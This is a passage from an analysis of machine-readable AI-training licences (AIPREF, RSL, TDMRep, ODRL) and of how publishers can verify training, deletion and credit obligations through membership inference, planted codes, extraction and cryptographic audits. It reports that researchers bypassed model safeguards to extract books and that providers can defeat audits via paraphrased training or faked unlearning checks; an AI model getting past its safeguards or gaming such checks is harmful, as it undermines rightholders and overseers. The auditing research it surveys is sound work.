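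When licences come from different places, RSL gives the most specific one precedence over broader ones. If two licences conflict, the client must honour the most restrictive combination. Both principles favour the photographer here. If the newspaper had refused training for the whole site and the photographer had allowed it, the principles would lead to opposite results. One developer could follow the licence in the PDF because it is more specific, while another could treat the two licences as conflicting and not train on the work.

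TDMRep lets document metadata override the site's file, so the photographer prevails in both situations. In ODRL, once a crawler merges the two policies, the result again depends on the `conflict` property. If the policies set that property to different values and their rules conflict, the merged policy is void.

ODRL's rule for resolving conflicts between policies does not consider which party owns the work. In the W3C's own example, one party, `owner:181`, permits any use of an asset, while another, `owner:182`, issues a policy for the same asset that prohibits printing. Both policies set `conflict` to `perm`, so the first party's permission overrides the prohibition.

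This table shows the results for the press kit, the photographer's PDF, and the reversed situation. The results are for a crawler or server that has read all the statements and merges ODRL policies with the same setting, and for a TDMRep file that lists the press kit first. TDMRep's results apply to all text and data mining.

| Language and setting | Press kit in general | PDF in the press kit that refuses training | PDF that allows training on a site that refuses it |
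|---|---|---|---|
| AIPREF | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| RSL | Allowed | Refused | Allowed or refused, depending on the reading |
| TDMRep | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| ODRL, default (`invalid`) | No valid policy | No valid policy | No valid policy |
| ODRL, `perm` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| ODRL, `prohibit` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| XACML, deny-overrides | Refused | Refused | Refused |
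| XACML, permit-overrides | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| XACML, first-applicable | Depends on the order | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

A converter between these languages would have to carry over the rule for resolving conflicts as well as the words. If a newspaper translated its AIPREF lines into an ODRL policy and left the `conflict` property at its default, the policy would be void even though each rule was translated correctly.

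### Should the strictest statement prevail?

AIPREF's rule has a useful mathematical property. Thomson (2026), in *Priority conflict between HTTP Header and Robots.txt in draft-ietf-aipref-attach*, explains that the vocabulary treats all sources as equal by default. The order of values is then

*n > y > unknown*

and the result is always the highest value that any source has given. It does not matter in which order a crawler finds the statements, or how many times it finds the same one. Another statement can turn a yes into a no but never a no into a yes, so a company that has found one refusal can stop looking. The rule also needs no information about who is speaking, which suits a system that has none.

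There is also a substantive argument for following the more restrictive statement when two conflict. A work can have several rightholders, and permission from one generally doesn't waive the others' rights. If a newspaper allows training on its press kit, for example, the photographer hasn't necessarily consented. Wrongly excluding a work is also easier to correct than wrongly including it. A company can add a missing photograph when it trains its next model, but removing one from a model it has already trained is much harder.

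The main objection is that anyone in the chain can veto the author. Suppose a scientist publishes an open-access paper and embeds a permission for AI training because she wants the work to spread. If the repository's hosting company refuses training by default, the refusal prevails, and nothing the scientist adds to the paper can change that. The company's refusal counts even if it has no rights in the paper and does not know the paper exists. This situation could be common, because many opt-outs come from vendor defaults.

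In February 2026, a newcomer to the IETF group raised a narrower version of the problem by asking what should happen if a page's HTTP header allows training but robots.txt refuses it. Thomson answered that the refusal prevails. Mueller wanted the more specific signal to prevail, because a robots.txt rule for `/foo` also covers `/foo/bar` and `/foobarbuzz`, while a header covers only the page it accompanies. Martin (2026), who founded a company that licenses web content for AI, agreed with Mueller and compared the idea to web design, where an element's style overrides the page's. Thomson replied that an attachment method may already claim a stronger precedence, but was unsure whether the need was common enough to justify a more complicated vocabulary. The attachment draft of August 2026 defines no such precedence.

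Mueller and Martin are right to let the more specific statement prevail in their case, because a site's header and its robots.txt file normally come from the same operator, who presumably wants a specific exception to override a general rule. But specificity is a poor substitute for authority when the statements come from different parties. A platform can add a header that allows training on a single photograph, which would be more specific than the photographer's refusal for a whole portfolio. The platform can also strip the photographer's metadata on upload, leaving only its own statement.

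A better rule would ignore statements from parties without authority. When one party's statements conflict, the narrower one would prevail, and when different parties with rights in the work disagree, the refusal would prevail. Software could apply this rule only if each statement identified its source and the source could prove its authority, and current formats generally support neither. Until they support both, letting the refusal prevail is safer for rightholders who object. This disadvantages authors who want wide use, but vendors could reduce that disadvantage considerably by leaving the AIPREF preference unset until the site's owner has made a choice.

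### What silence means

Most sites publish no statement about AI training, so the rule for missing statements affects far more works than any rule for conflicting ones. AIPREF records a missing preference as "unknown" and doesn't specify which default a company should then apply. RSL requires a client that can't obtain a valid licence document to treat the work as unlicensed. ODRL doesn't specify whether a use is allowed if the policy doesn't mention it, and XACML returns NotApplicable for such a use.

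These differences also mean that a syntax error can open a work to training under AIPREF but close it under RSL. If the error voids an AIPREF line, a company that trains by default will train on the work. If it makes an RSL file invalid, the work counts as unlicensed.

When an owner doesn't mention a use, whether it is allowed can also depend on what they wrote about other uses. An RSL licence that permits only `ai-input` excludes training and search, because a list of permitted uses is exhaustive, but a licence that only prohibits `ai-all` still allows search, as an example in the specification shows. An owner who switches from the second licence to the first could therefore drop out of search results without mentioning search.

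RSL's default binds a company only if the law or a contract gives it force. If the owner of a publicly accessible work in the EU says nothing, the general exception for mining remains available, whatever RSL calls the work. Participants in the IAB's workshop worried that this makes an opt-out system favour past uses. Material that people published before they had heard of language models has no preference attached, and some of it, such as an abandoned blog from 2009, probably never will, so it stays open to uses its authors could not have foreseen.

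### Contracts that override signals

A company may also have a private agreement that the public signals don't show. Keller and Thomson expect that an agreement explicitly permitting a use will override a machine-readable refusal, unless the agreement's terms provide otherwise. A newspaper could then refuse training to everyone in robots.txt and sell one developer permission to train, without changing the file. According to the IETF's minutes, two participants at the April 2026 meeting asked for preferences detailed enough to reflect how private agreements override general signals.

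The newspaper could publish the exception by giving the developer's crawler its own group with `train-ai=y`. Competitors could then see the deal, and a refusal in the photographer's metadata would still override the permission under AIPREF's combining rule. The private contract can override the parties' own signals, but it doesn't cover the portraits if the newspaper never obtained the right to license them.

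This may give the scientist with the open-access paper a way round the hosting company's refusal, because an open licence that expressly allowed training could count as a more specific arrangement. But the developer would have to look for the licence after finding the refusal, and it has little reason to do so for one paper among millions.

Contracts can restrict use as well as permit it. The Copyright Directive protects its exception for scientific research against contrary contract terms, but not the general exception in Article 4. Lawenda concludes that a website's terms may exclude general mining. A developer could therefore find no refusal in any machine-readable file and still be bound by an agreement it accepted when it opened an account.

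### Statements that change

An owner's earlier and later statements can also conflict. AIPREF fixes a preference when a crawler fetches the page, so a developer may hold two copies of the same article with different preferences, one collected before the newspaper changed its preference and one after. Illyes and Thomson specify that a preference in an HTTP header applies to the content of that message. This suggests that each copy keeps its own preference, and that the developer could train on the older copy if its preference allowed training.

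Someone could instead treat both copies as one work with two statements. The combining rule doesn't depend on dates, so the refusal would prevail even if it were older. A newspaper that refused training in 2025 and wanted to allow it in 2026 would remain bound by its refusal for as long as the developer kept the first copy. The drafts don't specify which reading applies when the copies come from different archives.

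RSL handles changed terms better by making clients recheck the licence. In ODRL, a later issue date does not give a new policy priority over an old one unless the old one names it as its replacement. A registry could keep a dated history of each work's terms, but a developer would still need to know which date matters: when it collected the copy, started training or released the model.

Shoptet's new default makes this a practical question. If a developer collected a Czech shop's pages in July 2026, the copies probably carry no training preference, while copies collected in October probably carry a refusal, even though in many cases the shopkeeper did nothing in between.

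## Verifiability: what can be checked after content has been taken in

A developer that holds July and October copies of a Czech shop's pages might promise to train only on the July copies, which carry no refusal. The shopkeeper has no way to check. A forbidden fetch leaves an entry in the shop's server logs, but a forbidden training run leaves nothing there. Many people conclude that nobody outside an AI company can verify any obligation that begins after ingestion. Their argument has three parts:

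1. The company stores content, trains on it and retrieves it on its own computers, where outsiders cannot observe these uses.
2. Outsiders can observe a model's answers, but these are weak evidence of which texts the company used for training.
3. Deletion leaves no public trace, so an owner cannot tell a company that deleted an article from one that kept it.

Retrieval can be checked because retrieved text often reaches the answer almost unchanged. Researchers put unguessable codes on two websites and learned that three companies' services reused pages fetched for other customers. They did this without access to the companies' servers. Training is much harder to detect because it mixes each article with millions of others.

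### Membership inference

Membership inference is the usual way to look for a text's effect on a model. It estimates from the model's behaviour whether the text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on classifiers, including some built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which here means a word or part of a word. Training raises the probabilities of the texts it uses. For a text *x* with tokens *w₁* to *wₙ*, the model's loss is:

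*L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)*

A low loss means that the model predicts the text well, perhaps because it was trained on that text. But a press release full of stock phrases also has a low loss, so better tests subtract the loss of a reference model that was not trained on the text. The tester then flags every text whose score passes a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags by mistake. The AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unused one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

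Early results on language models looked impressive because the texts used in training and the unused texts came from different periods. In a benchmark called WikiMIA, the used texts were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the unused ones were about events since the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a classifier that used only the words on the pages, without consulting a model. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it identified 94.7 per cent of the used texts, while the best published test identified 43.2 per cent. Classifiers of this kind beat the published tests on all eight benchmarks in the paper.

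*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by taking both groups of texts from the Pile, a public dataset with a portion set aside from training. Five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters produced an AUC below 0.6 for almost every type of text. One reason is that developers usually train on each text only about once. Another is that the texts used in training share a lot of wording with the unused ones. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data.

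### Why a low false-positive rate is hard to show

A publisher that accuses a company needs to show that its test would rarely flag an article the company had not used. For an article *x*, that rate is:

*FPR = Pr(the test flags x | the company trained the model without x)*

Measuring it directly would require retraining the model without the article, ideally many times. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that publishers can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computing.

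The obvious substitutes also fail. Articles from after the model's training period, as in WikiMIA, differ from earlier ones in age and topic. Unpublished drafts fail because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne instead. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it had learned from reviews and fan pages.

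Researchers can retrain smaller models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters, as references for one of the strongest known tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. The test clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

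The best evidence on a realistic training run comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which they were used. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one document from each pair and inserted it into one official stage of training. As a reference, they used the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

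Training on a new document once made its tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average. In 85.4 per cent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But the gains varied so much that the main test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Scientific papers that neither model had seen also became about 4 per cent more probable, because the inserted material included many other scientific papers. A newspaper could therefore mistake training on its rivals' articles for training on its own.

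Some material is easier to detect. With a separate threshold for short Stack Exchange posts, the test detected 52 per cent of them. For scientific papers, the rate rose from 6 per cent with one copy to 79 per cent with eight, though the samples with several copies were small. A news agency report that many sites reprint might be detectable for the same reason. But *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard tests confuse training on one exact record with training on close variants. So the agency could show that some version of its report was probably in the data, but not that the company had taken it from a site that refused training.

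### A claim over 10,000 articles

Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, and its test performs as well as the one on OLMo. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it would produce these results on average:

| Articles the company used | Used articles flagged | Unused articles flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 114 | 17% |
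| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 240 | 79% |

The newspaper sees only the total number of flagged articles. If that total is 114, the newspaper can't tell whether the company used 500 articles or none, because chance could easily move the count by ten or more. If the company used half the archive, the total is clearly suspicious, but about one in five flagged articles is a false accusation, and the test misses 4,810 of the articles the company used.

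*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a way to list suspected training documents while keeping the expected share of false accusations below a chosen limit. The tester needs comparable documents that the company definitely did not use, and a few for which the company has disclosed whether it used them. The limit can make the list very short. Banaei and colleagues applied a similar procedure with a 5 per cent limit to their main test, and the list was empty even when half the candidates had been in the training data.

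A company that expects membership tests can also weaken them by training on paraphrases instead of the original texts. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models this way in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. The models still learned the content, but nine membership tests performed much worse. A negative result therefore does not prove that a company didn't use the texts.

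### Testing a whole archive

Evidence that is too weak for one article can be strong for a thousand. Dataset inference asks whether a company trained on a collection, and Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe it as a procedure for settling disputes:

1. The owner supplies the suspected texts and a set of similar texts that it has never published, such as drafts.
2. An arbiter runs many membership tests on half of each set and learns which ones separate the two.
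3. The arbiter scores the other halves with those tests and checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

The procedure needs about 1,000 passages, and the company has to give the arbiter the model's token probabilities. On models trained on the Pile, the procedure detected the training texts in every part of the dataset and produced no false positives when the researchers compared two sets that weren't used for training.

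With an almost ideal reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs with a reference model that a real tester could obtain, the version of OLMo published before the stage of training that included the collection.

Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent difference between the two sets. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused scientific papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. A fair comparison is hard to find even within one person's work. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a measurable difference between an author's blog posts used for training and randomly chosen posts held back from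 it. It also warns that a dishonest owner could deliberately choose unsuitable comparison texts.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison on random strings that already appear in some texts, such as shortened links and file fingerprints. Anyone can generate more strings of the same type, and a model that never trained on the text should be no more likely to produce the published strings than the new ones. This works well for discussions of software, which contain many such strings, but a newspaper archive probably has far fewer.

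Many commercial services also hide token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) works without them by fine-tuning the suspected model on part of the collection and comparing its answers before and after. The owner needs permission to fine-tune the model and still has to supply some text that the model has definitely not seen.

A positive result for the whole archive would be good evidence against a company that had promised not to train on any of it. It would not show which articles the company used, so it could not be used to work out a per-article fee. A positive result also becomes less convincing when many owners run the test. If 1,000 publishers test a model that used none of their archives, and the test has a 5 per cent false positive rate, about 50 of them will wrongly get a positive result.

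### Planted text

An owner can avoid most of these statistical problems by preparing before publication. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing a code at random from a long list, hiding it in the article's HTML and keeping the other codes secret. After the company releases its model, the owner ranks all the codes by the probability the model assigns to them.

Suppose the list has 1,000 codes and the published one ranks among the top ten. If the model never trained on it, any of the 1,000 codes was equally likely to be the one the owner published, so this would happen at most 1 per cent of the time. In general, for a list of *N* codes and a cutoff at rank *k*:

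*FPR ≤ k/N*

The owner doesn't need to know about the company's other data or how it trained the model. The calculation holds as long as the owner chose the code at random and publishing it didn't affect the rest of the training data. A meaningless string that no reader sees should meet the second condition.

It is hard to get a large model to learn the code. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into thousands of public-domain books before a team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. These "copyright traps" resemble the fictitious streets that mapmakers add to catch copyists. A 100-token passage that appeared 1,000 times in a book was detectable with an AUC of 0.748, but passages that appeared 100 times were not. A newspaper could instead put one passage in 1,000 articles, but this would test whether a model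 had trained on the archive rather than on a particular article.

Developers often remove repeated passages from training data to improve its quality, which could also remove the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using slightly different copies of a trap, which survive this cleaning better but probably make the text less pleasant to read. A company that looked for traps could still find some.

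Watermarking spreads the signal through the whole text. The owner uses software to rephrase an article in a way that leaves a statistical pattern, publishes that version, and later tests the model for the pattern. In *Perturb Your Data* (2025), with 500 samples, the p-value (the probability of such a result by chance) was at least a billion times smaller for text used in training than for unused text. The experiment further trained an existing small model, so it does not show how strong the signal would be in a large commercial one. The method also needs the model's token probabilities. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tested a related method on paper abstracts and blog posts, and notes that rephrasing can introduce errors. Few newspapers would accept that risk in a report about a court case, and neither method helps with articles that are already online.

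Planted text could also help detect breaches of the ban on passing content on. If a publisher gave each licensee a copy with a different code and one of the codes turned up in another company's model, the publisher would know which copy had leaked.

### Passages that a model can reproduce

A model that reproduces several pages of a novel almost word for word was very probably trained on that text. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt does not contain it.

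Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four commercial models between August and September 2025. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered almost verbatim in one run with each model:

| Model | Share recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
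| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a fair way to rank them. The researchers tried eleven books in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation across 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The largest Llama 3 and 3.1 models had memorised most of several books, but for many other books, no model had memorised much of the text verbatim.

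Extraction therefore works best for famous works, which have many copies and quotations online. Failing to extract a local newspaper's article would be almost no evidence about whether a company had trained on it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily a membership test could detect it. A successful extraction also does not show where the company got its copy, which matters if the owner licensed the work to one site and refused use on another.

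Courts have considered this evidence. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two American cases, one against Anthropic and one against Meta, noted that the authors had not convincingly shown that the models could output copies of their books. In a German case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, the court held that both the extracted text and the memorised text inside the model could be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

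### Evidence from inside the company

An auditor with access to the training data can replace most of this statistical work with a text search. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's published data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their documents. They removed 156 candidates that the model could already have seen. Such a search can miss paraphrases, but it can find an individual article without estimating a probability.

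The auditor also needs the training log, because a company may store articles that it never uses for training. OLMo's published settings allowed the team to reconstruct the exact sequence of more than 12 million blocks of text. Most companies publish neither the data nor the sequence, so an auditor would depend on the records they provided, and a company could remove a dataset from those records before the audit.

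Cryptography could make such omissions harder. A company can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its training data and its model, then proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later query the committed data and receive answers with proofs. In principle, a publisher could learn that a particular file was absent without seeing the rest of the dataset.

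Proving a whole training run still requires far too much computation for large language models. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the company instead commits to its finished model, an auditor chooses some texts, and the company proves the model's loss on them without revealing its parameters. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A publisher could use this method to get trustworthy figures for dataset inference from a company that hides its model's probabilities, but would still need suitable comparison texts. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties an answer to a model associated with an approved dataset, but does not verify the complete training process.

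The training summary that EU law requires also gives some owners evidence of scraping. The duty to publish it has applied since 2 August 2025, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) notes that the Commission issued the template only nine days earlier. An owner whose site is among the listed domains has good evidence that the company scraped it, and can use that evidence to ask for details. The summary doesn't show whether the company scraped sites below the cutoff for listing.

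A lawsuit can reveal much more, because in American civil cases each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents before trial, and employees may have to answer questions under oath. Ertan and colleagues point out that the ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions about its use of books, with no technical analysis of the model. A lawsuit is probably the most reliable way for an owner to establish what happened, but it is slow and expensive. The owner also needs enough evidence to begin one, which may be where a positive result from dataset inference or a planted code is most useful.

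### Withdrawal from an index, a dataset and a model

The tenth demand includes the right to withdraw permission later. What a company must do, and what an owner can check, depends on where the content is.

A company can delete an article's entry and embeddings from a search or retrieval index, and new answers should then stop using the article. The owner can test this by putting a code on a page, confirming from one account that the chatbot can find it, then removing the page and asking from another account after the deadline. If the chatbot still gives the code, a copy has survived. A failed deletion can therefore leave a public trace, contrary to the third part of the sceptics' argument. If the chatbot doesn't give the code, the test shows only that the service no longer uses the copy in its answers, and the file may remain in storage.

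To remove an article from a stored dataset, the company has to delete it from every version and backup. If the dataset is public, anyone can search the new version to confirm the article is gone, but people who downloaded earlier versions keep their copies. If the dataset is private, only the company or an auditor with access to its storage can check.

A trained model contains no separate entry to delete. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data after training. Let *A(D)* be the model that training method *A* produces from dataset *D*, and let *F* be the data to forget. Exact unlearning has to produce models with the same probabilities as *A(D∖F)*, a model trained from the beginning without *F*. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set *S* of possible models, the unlearned model *U* must satisfy:

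*Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(D∖F) ∈ S) + δ*

The same must hold with *U* and *A(D∖F)* exchanged. Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean that the two are harder to tell apart.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes exact unlearning as infeasible for large language models. One method divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so the company has to repeat only some of the training, but even this requires too many resources at that scale. The survey also distinguishes real deletion from suppression, in which the model keeps the information but stops producing it. An owner can't tell which has happened by asking the model to recite an article.

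Companies can present a membership score near 0.5 as evidence that a model has forgotten a text. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this measure by retraining small fine-tuned models without the deleted records. The retrained models scored close to 0.5, as expected, on a benchmark of scientific papers. They did not on BookMIA, a benchmark of books, so the test would have rejected a genuine deletion. This fits Das and colleagues' earlier finding that BookMIA's two groups of books can be separated without querying any model. On the scientific-paper benchmark, where the score was meaningful, none of the three approximate deletion methods passed Gulati and Wunder's combined test of forgetting and usefulness in any setting they tried.

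The company also controls the answers an outside tester sees. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider could pass output-based checks without changing the model's internal state. Checking the internal state caught almost every such case.

Further training weakens the effect of an article but does not reliably remove it. In the OLMo experiment, documents from early in the stage kept at most 21 per cent of their initial effect by the end of the stage, and the later training that turned the model into an assistant left most of the remaining effect in place. An owner who withdraws permission can realistically ask the company to stop using the article in its index, delete stored copies and leave it out of the next model. A planted code could help check whether the company left the article out. But if the company builds the next model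 from the old one's parameters or output, the code might still leave a signal even though the company did not use the article again.

### Credit and payment for answers

Credit is easier to check than training because it appears in the answer. A publisher can ask questions whose answers appear only in its own reporting, so the system probably used its article or a copy of it. If 380 of 400 such answers contain a visible link, the linking rate for questions of this kind is about 95 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

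The rate a publisher measures with its test accounts may not apply to ordinary users, because they ask different questions and the company could recognise the test accounts. When several newspapers report the same event, the publisher also can't tell whether an answer without a link relied on its article or a rival's. To check, the publisher would need the company's record of which passages its system gave to the model.

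Payment per answer depends on the total number of answers that use the content, which sampling cannot provide. A newspaper that finds its articles in 3 per cent of sampled answers about its city still does not know whether users asked 10,000 such questions or ten million. Visits from links in the answers give a rough minimum. If a company reports 10,000 uses in a month and the newspaper's server records 12,000 visits from the chatbot's links, the report is probably too low. But most uses may bring no visit, so the minimum could be far below the real number.

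The publisher can learn more if the company must report individual uses, as RSL's reporting terms can require. The publisher could ask 500 questions from accounts the company does not recognize, save every answer that uses its articles, and look for those answers in the report. If all 500 answers used its articles but only 375 appear, the company is probably leaving out about a quarter of all uses. Monthly totals alone do not allow this check. However, detailed records can reveal what users asked, so a company may reasonably want an independent auditor to do the matching.

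The table shows what owners can detect by themselves and who could verify each obligation more fully.

| Obligation | What the owner can detect from outside | Who could verify it more fully, and with what access |
|---|---|---|
| No training on an archive | Use of the archive, with planted text or comparable unpublished text, usually with token probabilities | An auditor or court with the training data and logs |
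| No training on one article | Rarely anything, unless the model reproduces it or saw many copies | An auditor or court with the training data and logs |
| Training for research only | Nothing about the purpose | An auditor with training logs, contracts and records of how the company uses the model |
| No generated summaries | Summaries in sampled answers | An auditor with a random sample of all answers |
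| Credit in every answer | Missing links in answers to questions about exclusive reporting | An auditor with answers and the passages used for each |
| Payment per crawl | The number of requests from crawlers that identify themselves | The owner, with its own server logs |
| Payment per answer | A rough minimum from visits, or omissions from a detailed report | An auditor with complete answer logs |
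| Deletion from an index | Copies that still appear in answers | An auditor with access to the index |
| Deletion from storage | Nothing, unless the company uses or leaks the copy | An auditor with access to storage and backups |
| No passing on of files | A licensee's planted code in another company's model | An auditor or court with both companies' records |
| No training of a second model on the first one's output | Rarely anything | An auditor with the training data and logs of both models |
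| Removal from a trained model | Continued reproduction of the text, but not its real removal | An auditor who can supervise retraining without the text |
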